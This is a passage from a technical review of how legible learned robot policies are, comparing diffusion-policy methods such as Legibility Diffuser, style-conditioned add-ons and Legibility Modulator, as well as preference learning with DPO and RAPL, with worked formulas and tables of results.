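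The score divides the squared distance between the robot and the wrong block at each step by the step number, then adds up the results, so early separation counts most. Bronars and colleagues, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues (March 2026), both used the plain distance instead. They also rescaled the results so that the least legible demonstrations get 0 and the most legible get 1. The scores below are therefore comparable only within a row.

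| Task | Plain diffusion policy | Average demonstration | Most legible demonstration | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronars and colleagues, physical arm | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Bronars and colleagues, simulated arm | 0.77 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2025 study, two dimensions | 1.54 | not reported | 2.02 | 100% |
| 2025 study, three dimensions | 3.05 | not reported | 3.94 | 100% |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues, simulated arm in ambiguous scenes | 0.52 | 0.46 | 1.00 | over 98% |
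| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues, wheeled robot in ambiguous scenes | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.00 | over 98% |

In most of the rows that give an average for the demonstrations, the policy scored close to that average, as expected from imitation. The exception is Bronars and colleagues' simulated arm, where the policy scored much better than its demonstrations. They don't explain why, but the result shows that imitation can shift the mixture as well as copy it.

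Jacquet Crétides and colleagues trained their policy on 200 computer-generated paths per task, ranging from nearly straight to strongly curved. They say the plain policy captures the entire data distribution, and their plots for the wheeled robot show its paths fanning out as the training paths do. For the simulated arm, however, the policy's scores vary by ±0.06 around their average, compared with ±0.22 for the demonstrations, so the policy may have reproduced the middle of the distribution better than its extremes.

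The plain policy also took detours whether or not they were useful. The simulated arm's paths were about as efficient when the goals were easy to confuse (0.67) as when they weren't (0.65). The wheeled robot was less efficient in the clear scenes (0.61) than in the ambiguous ones (0.77). A robot moving for an observer's benefit would save its detours for the ambiguous scenes.

These results show that high success can hide low legibility scores. They are weaker evidence of how large the loss would be in practice. In the 2025 and 2026 studies, programs generated the demonstrations to cover a wide range of curves, and a wider range automatically puts the best path further from the average. The path with the highest legibility score also isn't necessarily the one people would read best, because moving away from the wrong block always raises the score, even when the swing is wide enough to confuse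 people. None of the three studies tested its scores on human observers.

### Policies that average the modes

A policy that blends the two reaches in the example would follow a path 80% of the way from the wide one to the direct one. Halfway through, the hand would be at $(0.65, 2)$, a little to the right of the direct path. The whole blended path has a legibility score of about 0.62, almost the same as the mixture's average. The path is the same every time, so the observer can learn it. Averaging does no harm here, and a regular collaborator might prefer the blended path.

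Averaging does more damage when demonstrators swing in different directions. If half swing out to the right and half swing equally far to the left, the average is the direct path, so the robot loses the legible swing that half the demonstrations contained. If an obstacle is in the middle, the average path may run into it.

The effect of averaging on legibility is inferred from geometry, but researchers have measured its effect on task success. Pan and colleagues replaced their policy's randomly sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% with the T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% in a tool-hanging task. This fits their finding that the policy had hardly any separate modes to blend.

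In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that averages overlapping plans as the robot moves. It made the motion much smoother but lowered the success rate on ten simulated tabletop tasks from 94.8% to 82.7%. They attribute such failures to blending incompatible ways of doing a task. The method also made the robot replan at every step, so averaging may not account for the whole drop.

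### Changing course between chunks

Most current policies plan a short sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, carry out part of it and then plan again. Zhan and colleagues used π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, which planned 50 actions and carried out 10 before replanning. Each new chunk started from fresh random noise, so it could belong to a different mode from the last one.

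*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose current action chunk passes above an obstacle and whose next chunk passes below it. Switching between the two requires a violent acceleration, and blending them produces poor actions.

A rough calculation shows how often this could happen. Suppose the policy plans three chunks during the ambiguous part of a reach and independently picks the direct style for each with probability 0.8. It keeps to one style with probability $0.8^3+0.2^3=0.52$, so nearly half of its reaches would change style on the way. The true figure should be lower, because once the arm has swung out, it is in a position from which most demonstrations continued the swing.

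Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated cube-stacking task. With demonstrations that contained several modes, the policy succeeded 96% of the time when it carried out eight actions before replanning, and only 78% when it replanned after every action. With demonstrations from a single trained agent, which had only one mode, success rose slightly with frequent replanning, from 55% to 62%. This is good evidence that switching between modes caused the drop.

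A policy can also complete most of its tasks while moving abruptly. Zhan and colleagues measured *jerk*, how abruptly the commanded motion changes, while π0.5 completed 94.8% of its tasks. Jerk averaged 0.195 at the boundaries between chunks and 0.094 inside them. Some of these jolts are reversals, where the new chunk moves in another direction, and others are small jumps in position with no change of direction. The average doesn't separate the two, but reversals would presumably matter much more to an observer trying to infer the robot's goal.

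A robot also pauses visibly between chunks if it stops to compute the next one, according to Black and colleagues. It can avoid this by planning while it moves, but *When to Switch* (2026) reports that it still stops whenever planning takes longer than its remaining actions. In tests on a physical robot, one setup went without a new command for 1.71 seconds per episode after the first call to the policy, while two others had no such pauses. In *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), a robot writing on a whiteboard with π0.5 left gaps and occasionally moved backwards between chunks, despite using a method meant to join them.

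Better demonstrations wouldn't remove all of these faults, because some come from timing. Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues (2026), in *JitterVLA*, sent identical commands to a simulated robot with different delays. A constant delay of up to 400 milliseconds left peak jerk unchanged at about 534 metres per second cubed, while an irregular delay raised it to 623. Filling in the motion between commands reduced jerk sharply, but the robot followed the intended path less closely. With recorded human reaches and an average delay of 200 milliseconds, the tracking error rose from 9.9 to 11.9 centimetres. This smoothing could also flatten a small deliberate swing, though they didn't test that.

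It is less certain how an observer would interpret a pause or reversal. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that hesitation may mean the robot is being cautious, giving way, replanning or failing. Under the observer model, a reversal is worse than a pause because the observer would take the first part of the movement as evidence for the wrong goal.

*Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) calculates a robot's predictability from its jerk, on the grounds that jerky movement looks erratic. Jerk is at best a partial measure, because a robot that moves smoothly around the unexpected side of an obstacle would score well but still surprise people nearby.

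### False starts beside a waiting person

Action chunks cause another problem when the robot has to wait for someone. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained π0.5 to help people assemble things, partly by handing them tools. In the demonstrations, the robot held a screwdriver until the person reached for it. If a chunk began just before that moment, the observation paired with it showed a person who wasn't ready, but the chunk's later actions included the handover. The policy therefore learned to sometimes follow a waiting scene with movement, and it occasionally moved too early.

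Xu and colleagues left the robot holding a tool beside a motionless person for five minutes. When it carried out 12 actions per chunk, it started a handover too early about seven times on average over two trials. With a correction that pulled the arm back towards its waiting position, it made no false starts. A false start misleads an observer differently from an ambiguous path, because the robot's goal may be clear but its timing is wrong.

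They then had 16 people assemble a radio with two versions of the robot. One replanned after four actions, and the other after 12, with the correction switched on. Eleven people preferred the longer chunks and described that robot as smoother and faster. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, and none of the questionnaires showed a significant difference. People finished sooner with the longer chunks, but the robot bumped their hands more often, an average of 0.5 times per person compared with 0.06.

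Xu and colleagues chose the longer chunks partly because consistent motion can be more legible. They didn't measure how soon people inferred what the robot was about to do, so the study can't show whether legibility contributed to the preference.

### Fine-tuning for success and speed

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve imitation policies. For example, *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2026) fine-tunes vision-language-action models with a few hours of practice on a real robot to make them faster and more precise.

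A reward for speed directly penalises a detour. Even a reward for success alone can penalise one, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Suppose the direct and wide reaches both always succeed, a success is worth 1, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. If the direct reach takes 100 steps, it is worth $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. The wide reach is 8.5% longer, so at the same speed it is worth about 0.34, and training favours the direct reach.

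*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuning often collapses a policy's varied behaviour into the one mode that earns the most reward. The paper is about keeping that variety and doesn't measure legibility, so the claim that the direct reach would survive is an inference from the reward. Without discounting or a reward for speed, the direct and legible reaches would earn the same, and training could settle on either. Some methods, including the one in *RL Token*, also keep the policy close to its original behaviour, which should slow the loss of variety.

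In the 80/20 example, fine-tuning would reduce average legibility only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59, and would make the robot more predictable because it would always move the same way. For a policy deliberately trained to swing wide, legibility would fall further, from 0.70 to 0.59. Developers couldn't detect this drop from the policy's success rate, which would stay the same.

### What nobody has tested on people

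No study appears to have measured how soon people can infer the goal of a robot running an ordinary learned policy, or how well they can predict its path. The ten people in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment watched learned policies, but the researchers had trained those policies to be legible. Ogunwoye and colleagues say they did not measure comfort, preference or trust, and offer their benchmark as a way to choose which conditions to test on people.

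In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants used information such as past success rates to judge whether a robot would succeed at a task. Some also wanted to know how fast, strong or dexterous it was. Participants were not asked to predict how the robot would move.

One guess, based on the tea experiment, is that a policy that copies people's reaches smoothly should resemble the predictable arm, while one that reverses direction between action chunks may be more like the functional arm. Repeating the experiment with a learned policy in place of the planner would show which arm it resembles more.

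## Making a trained policy move legibly

In the 80/20 example, a policy trained on mixed demonstrations swings wide on one reach in five. The simplest way to get more of those reaches would be to sample several plans from the policy and carry out the most legible one. With ten samples, there is an 89% chance that at least one swings wide. If only one demonstration in a hundred swung wide, the chance would fall to about 10%. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change which plans the policy generates.

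### Steering away from the other goal

Legibility Diffuser, the 2024 method by Bronars and colleagues, is trained as an ordinary diffusion policy. The network receives the robot's state and a goal, but the developers blank out the goal in some training examples, so the network also learns how the robot tends to move when no goal is specified.

The change comes when the robot runs. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise in its draft plan three times: for the true goal $g^*$, for an opposing goal $g^-$, and for no goal ($\varnothing$). The robot then uses a weighted combination:

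$$\hat\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon(g^*) - \alpha w\,\varepsilon(g^-) - (1-\alpha)\,w\,\varepsilon(\varnothing).$$

The paper also prints $g^*$ in the second term. This must be a misprint, because it leaves the opposing goal out of the formula, and the text describes a push away from that goal.

The *guidance weight* $w$ sets the strength of the push, and $w=0$ leaves the policy unchanged. The ratio $\alpha$ divides the push between the opposing goal and the no-goal estimate. The best values in the experiments were 0.9 and 1, so all or nearly all of the push was away from the opposing goal.

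### Why this resembles an observer's inference

The formula adapts *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for image generators. A noise estimate indicates which small change would make the draft more probable. Adding and subtracting these estimates amounts, roughly, to multiplying and dividing probabilities. With $\alpha=1$, the robot approximately draws a plan $A$ with probability proportional to

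$$p(A\mid g^*)\left[\frac{p(A\mid g^*)}{p(A\mid g^-)}\right]^{w}.$$

The first factor keeps the plan close to what demonstrators do when they head for the true goal. If an observer initially thinks both goals equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the expression in brackets is the odds they would give the true goal after seeing $A$. A larger $w$ therefore favours plans that would make the observer more confident in the true goal. In shared control, Liu and colleagues use the logarithm of a similar ratio as their score.

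Suppose demonstrators who want the right-hand cup first move straight ahead 80% of the time, right 19% of the time and left 1% of the time. For the left-hand cup, the figures for right and left are swapped. A first move straight ahead gives odds of 1 for the right-hand cup, so guidance leaves its weight at 0.80. A first move to the right gives odds of 19, so guidance with $w=1$ raises its weight from 0.19 to 3.61. The robot then starts to the right about 82% of the time, or about 99% with $w=2$. Because guidance multiplies existing probabilities, it could not make the robot start to the right if no demonstrator had ever done so.

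The formula only approximates an observer. It uses the latest stretch of movement, whereas a person may remember the whole path. Ho and Salimans also point out that a combination of learned noise estimates generally doesn't correspond exactly to any classifier.

The implied observer also differs from Dragan and Srinivasa's in knowing how the demonstrators move rather than assuming that the robot is efficient. Guidance could therefore amplify any statistical difference between the demonstrations for the two goals, even one that nobody would notice. If demonstrators happened to tilt the wrist slightly more when reaching for the right-hand cup, the robot might exaggerate the tilt.

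### Why the guidance has to fade

The odds keep rising as a plan becomes less like the demonstrations for the opposing goal, so the formula doesn't indicate when to stop. Suppose that early in the reach, the demonstrators' sideways positions follow a bell curve centred a distance $m$ to the right for one goal, and an equally wide curve centred $m$ to the left for the other. Multiplying out the formula with $\alpha=1$ gives a new bell curve centred at

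$$(1+2w)\,m.$$

With $w=5$, the hand would on average go 11 times as far out as in the demonstrations. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner would also exaggerate without limit if they hadn't capped the trajectory's cost, and the formula here has no such cap. A real network wouldn't follow the formula that far, but only because its noise estimates become unreliable where it had no training examples.

A constant push would also interfere with the task near the end of the reach. The gripper has to close on the right-hand cup, but a position slightly beyond it is further from the other cup and so more distinctive. Bronars and colleagues found that high weights took the robot into situations unlike its training data, from which it often couldn't recover.

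They therefore make the weight shrink. After carrying out $\tau_a$ actions, the robot multiplies $w$ by a factor $\gamma$ before it plans again:

$$w_t = \gamma\, w_{t-\tau_a}.$$

For reaching, the best $\gamma$ was 0.5. The physical arm started with a weight of 5 and the simulated one with 7.5, so both weights were below 1 by the fourth plan. Most of the guidance therefore comes at the start, when the observer can benefit most from it.

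Strong guidance has also proved risky on other tasks. In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) tested it in a simulated kitchen where nearly all human demonstrators completed four tasks. Their policy did so 63% of the time without guidance, but only 8% of the time with a guidance weight of 8. Its behavior also became less typical of the demonstrators. They began with the bottom burner in 10% of recordings, while the policy did so in 7% of attempts without guidance and 25% with strong guidance.

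Pearce and colleagues explain that guidance favours actions specific to a situation over actions that are common in it. Their guidance strengthened the influence of the robot's observation, whereas Legibility Diffuser keeps the observation in all three estimates and strengthens only the goal's influence, so the drop may not be the same size there. In *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* (2026), classifier-free guidance made another robot policy worse on eight tasks and better on four, with little change on one.

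### Results for reaching and for the kitchen

Bronars and colleagues tested the method on reaching for one of two blocks and on the kitchen task, in which a robot reveals its goal by the order in which it handles objects. The physical arm learned from 100 human demonstrations and the simulated one from 200. The table compares the guided policy's legibility with the best available, which is the most legible demonstration in the reaching task and going straight to the object that reveals the goal in the kitchen task.

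| Task | Legibility with guidance | Best available | Completion with guidance | Completion without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical arm | 0.68 | 1.00 | 97% | 97% |
| Simulated arm | 1.14 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Kitchen, telling object first in the usual order | 0.86 | 0.83 | 4.00 of 5 objects | 3.32 |
| Kitchen, telling object third | 0.55 | 0.78 | 3.48 | 3.54 |
| Kitchen, telling object sixth | 0.26 | 0.73 | 3.90 | 3.86 |

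Guidance raised legibility above the plain policy's in every row, from 0.42 to 0.68 on the physical arm. The robot completed about as much of each task as it did without guidance, except in the first kitchen task, where it completed more. Bronars and colleagues suggest that the plain policy sometimes handled an object that wasn't part of its goal, and that guidance prevented this.

In the last kitchen task, legibility rose by only 0.04 because the recordings contained almost no legible behaviour to favour. This task also needed different settings, with a weak guidance weight of 1 that stayed constant. The robot reveals its goal late, so guidance that faded early would have been gone before it was needed.

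The simulated arm scored higher than any of its demonstrations. It may have swung out further than the demonstrators did, as one would expect from the bell-curve example. It may also have moved more slowly, since the score sums distances over time and a reach that takes longer adds more of them.

### Exaggerating only in ambiguous scenes

Legibility Diffuser steers the robot away from the opposing goal even when the goals are too far apart to be confused. In March 2026, Jacquet Crétides and colleagues proposed a *Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, which exaggerates the motion only when the robot's goal would otherwise be ambiguous.

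They first train an ordinary diffusion policy of about 70 million parameters on 200 computer-generated demonstrations, then freeze it and train two add-on networks of about a million parameters each. One is trained on the 40 most legible demonstrations (the top 20%) and the other on the 40 most efficient. A third, much smaller network summarises where the goals are and how far apart they are.

From this summary, an add-on produces two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$. The frozen policy has a middle layer that holds a compressed description $h$ of the plan. The add-on changes it to

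$$h' = a\odot h + b,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Training adjusts the add-on until the policy reproduces its 40 demonstrations as closely as possible. Since the rest of the policy can't change, the add-on has to learn the difference between the chosen style and the policy's usual behaviour.

When the robot runs, a geometrical test picks the add-on. The researchers define a scene as ambiguous if, on the most efficient path, an observer's probability for the true goal is less than a set margin above the probability for some other goal. Instead of calculating these probabilities, the robot draws an ellipse around the line to its goal and checks whether another goal lies inside:

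$$(g^- - e)^\top M\,(g^- - e)\le 1.$$

The matrix $M$ sets the ellipse's size and direction, and $e$ is its centre, which lies more than halfway from the robot to the goal. The robot's position is one focus, so the ellipse extends beyond the goal. An object just behind the goal counts as confusing, while one well off to the side doesn't. If another goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot uses the legible add-on. Otherwise it uses the efficient one.

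The table compares the method with a version of Legibility Diffuser that Jacquet Crétides and colleagues rebuilt. Legibility and efficiency are both scaled so that 0 is the worst demonstration and 1 is the best. Scores below 0 or above 1 mean the robot did worse or better than every demonstration.

| Robot and method | Ambiguous: legibility | Ambiguous: efficiency | Clear: legibility | Clear: efficiency |
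|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Arm, style-conditioned | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Wheeled robot, Legibility Diffuser | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.06 | −0.07 |
| Wheeled robot, style-conditioned | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

In ambiguous scenes, the style-conditioned policy was more legible than the plain policy (0.52 for the arm, 0.42 for the wheeled robot) and less legible than Legibility Diffuser, but its paths were much shorter than Legibility Diffuser's. In clear scenes, it took more direct paths than either. All three methods reached the goal in more than 98% of attempts.

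The moderate legibility scores are about what the training data would allow. If the demonstrations' scores followed a bell curve, the top fifth would average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 0.77 for the arm and 0.68 for the wheeled robot. The method scored 0.70 and 0.64. Using only the top 5% to train the add-on might raise the scores, but would leave only ten examples.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to guidance. Legibility Diffuser ran with a starting weight of 4.5 in every scene, but a designer could use the same ellipse test to switch guidance off. With the weight at zero, it would behave like the plain policy, whose efficiency in clear scenes was 0.65 for the arm and 0.61 for the wheeled robot. The efficient add-on did better than that, so it improves efficiency more than switching off guidance would.

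A yes-or-no test can also make the robot harder to predict for people who work with it regularly. If someone nudges the second block a centimetre across the edge of the ellipse, the robot changes from a direct reach to a wide one, which a collaborator who does not know the rule may not expect.

### A setting from ambiguous to legible

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (October 2025) presents Legibility Modulator, a method that gives the robot a continuous setting $\ell$. The robot should move as legibly as it can at $\ell=1$, predictably at $0$, and as ambiguously as it can at $-1$. Ambiguous motion is meant for adversarial situations, where a robot may benefit from hiding its goal. Adjustable legibility also makes sense for cooperation, since some people who tried legible shared control found its highest setting too assertive.

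The policy learns what the setting means from labelled examples. A program generates many curved paths to each goal and records where each path strays furthest from the straight line. It keeps paths that stray furthest in different places, so the examples cover the whole range of styles.

The labels come from the information potential, $-\log P(g^*\mid q)$, where $q$ is the hand's position. To calculate it, the method assumes that positions are distributed around each goal in a bell curve of width $\sigma$. For two goals, this gives

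$$P(g^*\mid q)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\lVert q-g^-\rVert^2-\lVert q-g^*\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}.$$

With objects at $(1,4)$ and $(-1,4)$ and $\sigma=1$, this is the same formula, $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, that produced the runaway exaggeration in Dragan and Srinivasa's model. Here the collection of example paths limits how far the robot swings out. The two models differ when one goal is nearer to the starting point, because the information potential assigns that goal a higher probability before the robot moves.

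Each path gets a score that adds up the potential along the way, with more weight on early points. The program then ranks the $N$ paths to a goal from most ambiguous to most legible and converts the rank to a label:

$$\ell = 2\cdot\frac{\text{rank}}{N}-1.$$

The most legible path gets a label of 1 and the most ambiguous gets almost −1. A label of 0 means only that the path is in the middle of the ranking. A direct path gets this label if about as many examples bend towards the wrong goal as away from it, but a path that wanders first one way and then the other could get it too. Equal steps in $\ell$ are equal steps in rank, so moving the setting from 0.8 to 1 might make a large difference to an observer or hardly any.

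Two diffusion models then generate the motion. The first takes the start, the goal, a map of the potential and the desired $\ell$, and produces a rough path of eight points. The second turns that path into actions, using the goal and the robot's recent states. The researchers train the two separately, so the first learns the style and the second learns to execute it.

In simulated reaching with $\ell=1$, the method did about as well as Legibility Diffuser. The scores below use squared distance, so they can be compared only within a row.

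| Task | Legibility Diffuser | Legibility Modulator | Most legible demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, first block | 1.97 | 1.96 | 2.02 |
| Two dimensions, second block | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Three dimensions, first block | 3.85 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Three dimensions, second block | 3.95 | 3.95 | 3.74 |

Both methods reached the right block every time, while the plain policy scored roughly a fifth to a quarter lower. As the researchers raised the setting from −1 to 1, the paths changed smoothly from ambiguous to legible and the potential fell steadily. This control over legibility is the method's main advantage, since its most legible reaches are no better than Legibility Diffuser's.

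A better score on the potential can also mean little. For the first block in two dimensions, the plain policy's total was 0.0015 and Legibility Modulator's was 0.0004, where lower is better. Taken at face value, a total of 0.0015 means that the model already gave the true goal a probability above 99.8% from the first step of the plain policy's reach. People could not benefit from the improvement, nor would they be so certain after one step.

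### Distance as a stand-in for an observer

All three papers leave tests with people to future work. For reaching, they mostly rely on the distance score, which in its plain form is

$$\sum_t \frac{\lVert g^- - s_t\rVert}{t},$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's position at step $t$. The score rewards early separation from the wrong block, but it doesn't include the true goal at all.

The scene with objects at $(1,4)$ and $(-1,4)$ shows why that matters. The table gives scores for the direct and wide paths at the same three moments as before, and for an arm that waits at the start for the first quarter of the time and then goes straight to the true goal.

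| Path | Distance score | Dragan and Srinivasa's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| Wide | 5.9 | 0.70 |
| Wait, then direct | 6.3 | 0.55 |

The waiting arm gets the best distance score because it spends the longest time far from the wrong object, although an observer learns nothing while it waits. Squaring the distances gives the same ranking. The plotted paths in the three papers show real swings, so hesitation probably doesn't explain their results. But a developer who trained or selected policies by this score alone could end up with a robot that hesitates.

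Wallkotter and colleagues checked how well ten such scores match people's guesses. In their test with a physical arm, the score with the weakest correlation was one that compares the hand's distance to the right object with its distance to the others and gives more weight to early moments. That formula differs from the ones used here, but a gain from 0.42 to 0.68 in distance score still can't be converted into seconds saved by a person beside the robot.

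The kitchen score is more convincing because most observers would recognise that handling an object used for only one goal is evidence of that goal. The observer still has to know the possible goals.

### What the methods need to be given

All three methods depend on demonstrations that already contain legible motion. Guidance can make a rare legible motion common and may exaggerate it somewhat. But Jacquet Crétides and colleagues acknowledge that the style-conditioned policy is unlikely to be more legible than its training examples. Ordinary recordings probably contain few legible reaches, so a developer might have to ask some demonstrators to exaggerate their movements.

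Someone also has to specify the competing goals. The reaching experiments had only two blocks, so the choice was obvious. In the kitchen, a goal was any five of seven objects, which makes 21 possible goals. The researchers chose which of the other 20 the robot should distinguish its own goal from, but a person in the room might have had a different one in mind.

The papers present these methods as additions to visuomotor policies, but none of the tested policies turned camera images into actions. Legibility Diffuser received the positions of objects and of the robot, which on the physical arm came from printed markers. The style-conditioned policy received coordinates, which on a physical arm came from a separate object detector that located the blocks in the camera image. Planning on that arm took 5 seconds on average, about as long as with the plain policy, and a person waiting for it to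 move could easily lose more time than an early swing would save. Legibility Modulator processes an image, but that image is a map of the potential calculated from the goal positions.

A policy that works from images would need another way to represent the opposing goal. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) shows one possibility, steering an existing image-based diffusion policy with pictures of outcomes the user wants and outcomes they don't. A second network predicts what the scene will look like after a planned movement, and the method adjusts the plan so that the prediction looks more like the wanted pictures and less like the unwanted ones. On simulated tasks such as opening drawers and pressing switches, the robot achieved the wanted outcome 70% of the time on average.

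This resembles steering towards one goal and away from another, but it compares where movements end. A direct reach and a wide one both end with the gripper on the right-hand cup, so comparing the pictures wouldn't favour either. The second network could make the reach legible only if it predicted which cup an observer would name as the target halfway through the reach.

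## Learning the preference from rankings, corrections and shared work

Guidance and similar methods can make a trained policy more legible, but a designer still has to decide how legible it should be. The right amount depends on the person and the situation, so a robot might do better to learn it from the people it works with.

### From rankings to a policy

Suppose a person watches two clips of a robot, $A$ and $B$, and says which one they prefer. The *Bradley-Terry model* assumes that each clip has some hidden value $r$ to that person, and that they usually choose the more valuable one:

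$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

If two clips have equal values, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip's value is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. Given enough answers, a program can estimate the values.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train chatbots, uses the answers to train a separate reward model and then trains the policy to earn a high reward. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model. For a preferred plan $A^+$ and a rejected plan $A^-$, it adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce

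$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi(A^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(A^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss falls when the preferred plan gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the original policy. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

If this training worked perfectly, each plan's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, if people favour the wide reach in 70% of comparisons, the policy that swings wide on 20% of reaches would do so on about 58%. Like guidance, DPO multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't make a reach common if the policy never produces it.

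### Learning from a few rankings

Tian and colleagues report that 200 rankings of a single task take about a day. Few users would have the patience to train their own robot at that rate. Their method, RAPL (December 2024), needs only 20 rankings. It uses them to teach the robot's image encoder which visual features matter to the person.

The researchers first train a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that include several ways of doing the task. The user then ranks videos of the robot at work. From these rankings, the encoder learns to place videos that the user values similarly close together. For a video $i$, the probability that the user finds $j$ more similar to it than $k$ is

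$$\frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with closeness in place of value. The distance $d$ comes from matching the frames of the two videos at the lowest total cost. After this step, a new video earns a high reward if its frames closely match those of a video the user liked. The researchers used this reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, then fine-tuned the policy on them with DPO.

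Tests of RAPL on a physical arm used three tasks: picking up a cup by its handle, holding a fork by its handle and placing it gently in a bowl, and lifting a bag of chips by its edges. The scores below are the share of 15 trials in which the user approved of how the robot did the task.

| Policy | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
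| Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings labelled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, so RAPL's small leads over the hand-labelled rankings are weak evidence that it works better. Its improvement on the original policy is much larger, especially for the cup.

A simulated task with 150 rankings suggests why the encoder matters. The ordinary reward model relied heavily on parts of the image that were irrelevant to the task, such as the background and the robot's arm, while RAPL's encoder relied mostly on the objects and the place where the robot had to push them. That suits a preference about objects, but for legibility the arm matters most, and the encoder would learn to rely on it only if the rankings reflected its importance.

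### Which training objective works best

DPO may not be the best way to use preferences. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) compared it with several alternatives on a pair of robot arms folding trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. Each garment could be folded in three ways, and each way in turn served as the user's preference.

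For each preference, the researchers recorded 60 demonstrations of the preferred fold and used 60 of a different fold as examples of what to avoid. They did not collect rankings of clips. They trained a plain diffusion policy on the preferred folds alone. Each policy made ten attempts at each task and earned points for every correct pick and place, up to a total of 1. The last column averages the published scores over the nine tasks.

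| Method | How it uses the demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | Copies the preferred folds | 0.56 |
| DPO | Compares a preferred fold with an unwanted one | 0.55 |
| RPO | Compares each preferred fold with many unwanted ones, giving more weight to similar scenes | 0.61 |
| KTO | Labels each demonstration good or bad, without pairs | 0.66 |
| RKO | Combines KTO's labels with RPO's weighting | 0.69 |

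RKO, the researchers' own method, beat the plain policy on all nine tasks, while DPO did no better on average. Results varied a lot between attempts. Moletta and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success and, on that basis, estimated the probability that RKO is better than the plain policy at 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves.

Labelling single examples would also suit shared work. A person making tea with a robot sees one reach at a time and can say whether it was clear, but would struggle to compare it with a reach from ten minutes earlier.

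The preferences in these two studies concern how to grip an object or fold a garment, which a person can judge after the robot has finished. Neither study tried to teach legibility or measured how soon anyone could infer the robot's goal.

### A person who already knows the goal

When someone ranks a clip of a finished reach, they already know the goal because the clip ends with the robot's hand on a cup. They may have learned it even earlier from the instructions. They no longer need the motion to reveal the goal, so they may rank predictable motion above legible motion.

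In the online follow-up by Dragan and colleagues, about 70% of choices went to the direct reach once people had no goal to infer. The follow-up asked which reach people expected, not which they preferred, so a preference for the direct reach is an inference. The two could differ, although Hertel and colleagues found that people generally like efficient movement, which is consistent with the inference.

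If people ranking finished clips favoured the direct reach 70% of the time, DPO would lower the share of wide reaches in the example from 20% to about 4% instead of raising it. The robot would lose most of the legible motion it had learned from its demonstrators, and more rankings of the same kind would only make that result more certain.

A better procedure would ask for the preference while the goal is still in doubt:

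1. Show a scene with several candidate objects, without saying which one the robot will take.
2. Stop the clip a quarter or halfway through. Ask which object the robot is reaching for and how sure the person is, and let them answer "none of these".
3. Do the same with a second clip that shows a different style of movement. Choose its target at random, so that the first clip doesn't give it away.
4. Before showing how either reach ends, ask which robot the person would rather work beside.

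Asking observers to guess a robot's goal partway through its movement is an established way to test legibility. Their guesses can also serve as training data. Wallkötter and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a neural network learned to predict the goal an observer would name after seeing part of a path. Those predictions then became the reward for training a legible policy. The procedure here adds a question about preference, because a guess shows whether a movement was clear but not whether the clarity was worth a detour.

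The two kinds of answer could together estimate the weights in the earlier trade-off between legibility and extra movement. If $\Delta L$ is the wide path's advantage in legibility and $\Delta X$ is its extra length, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(\text{prefers the wide path})=\sigma(w\,\Delta L-k\,\Delta X).$$

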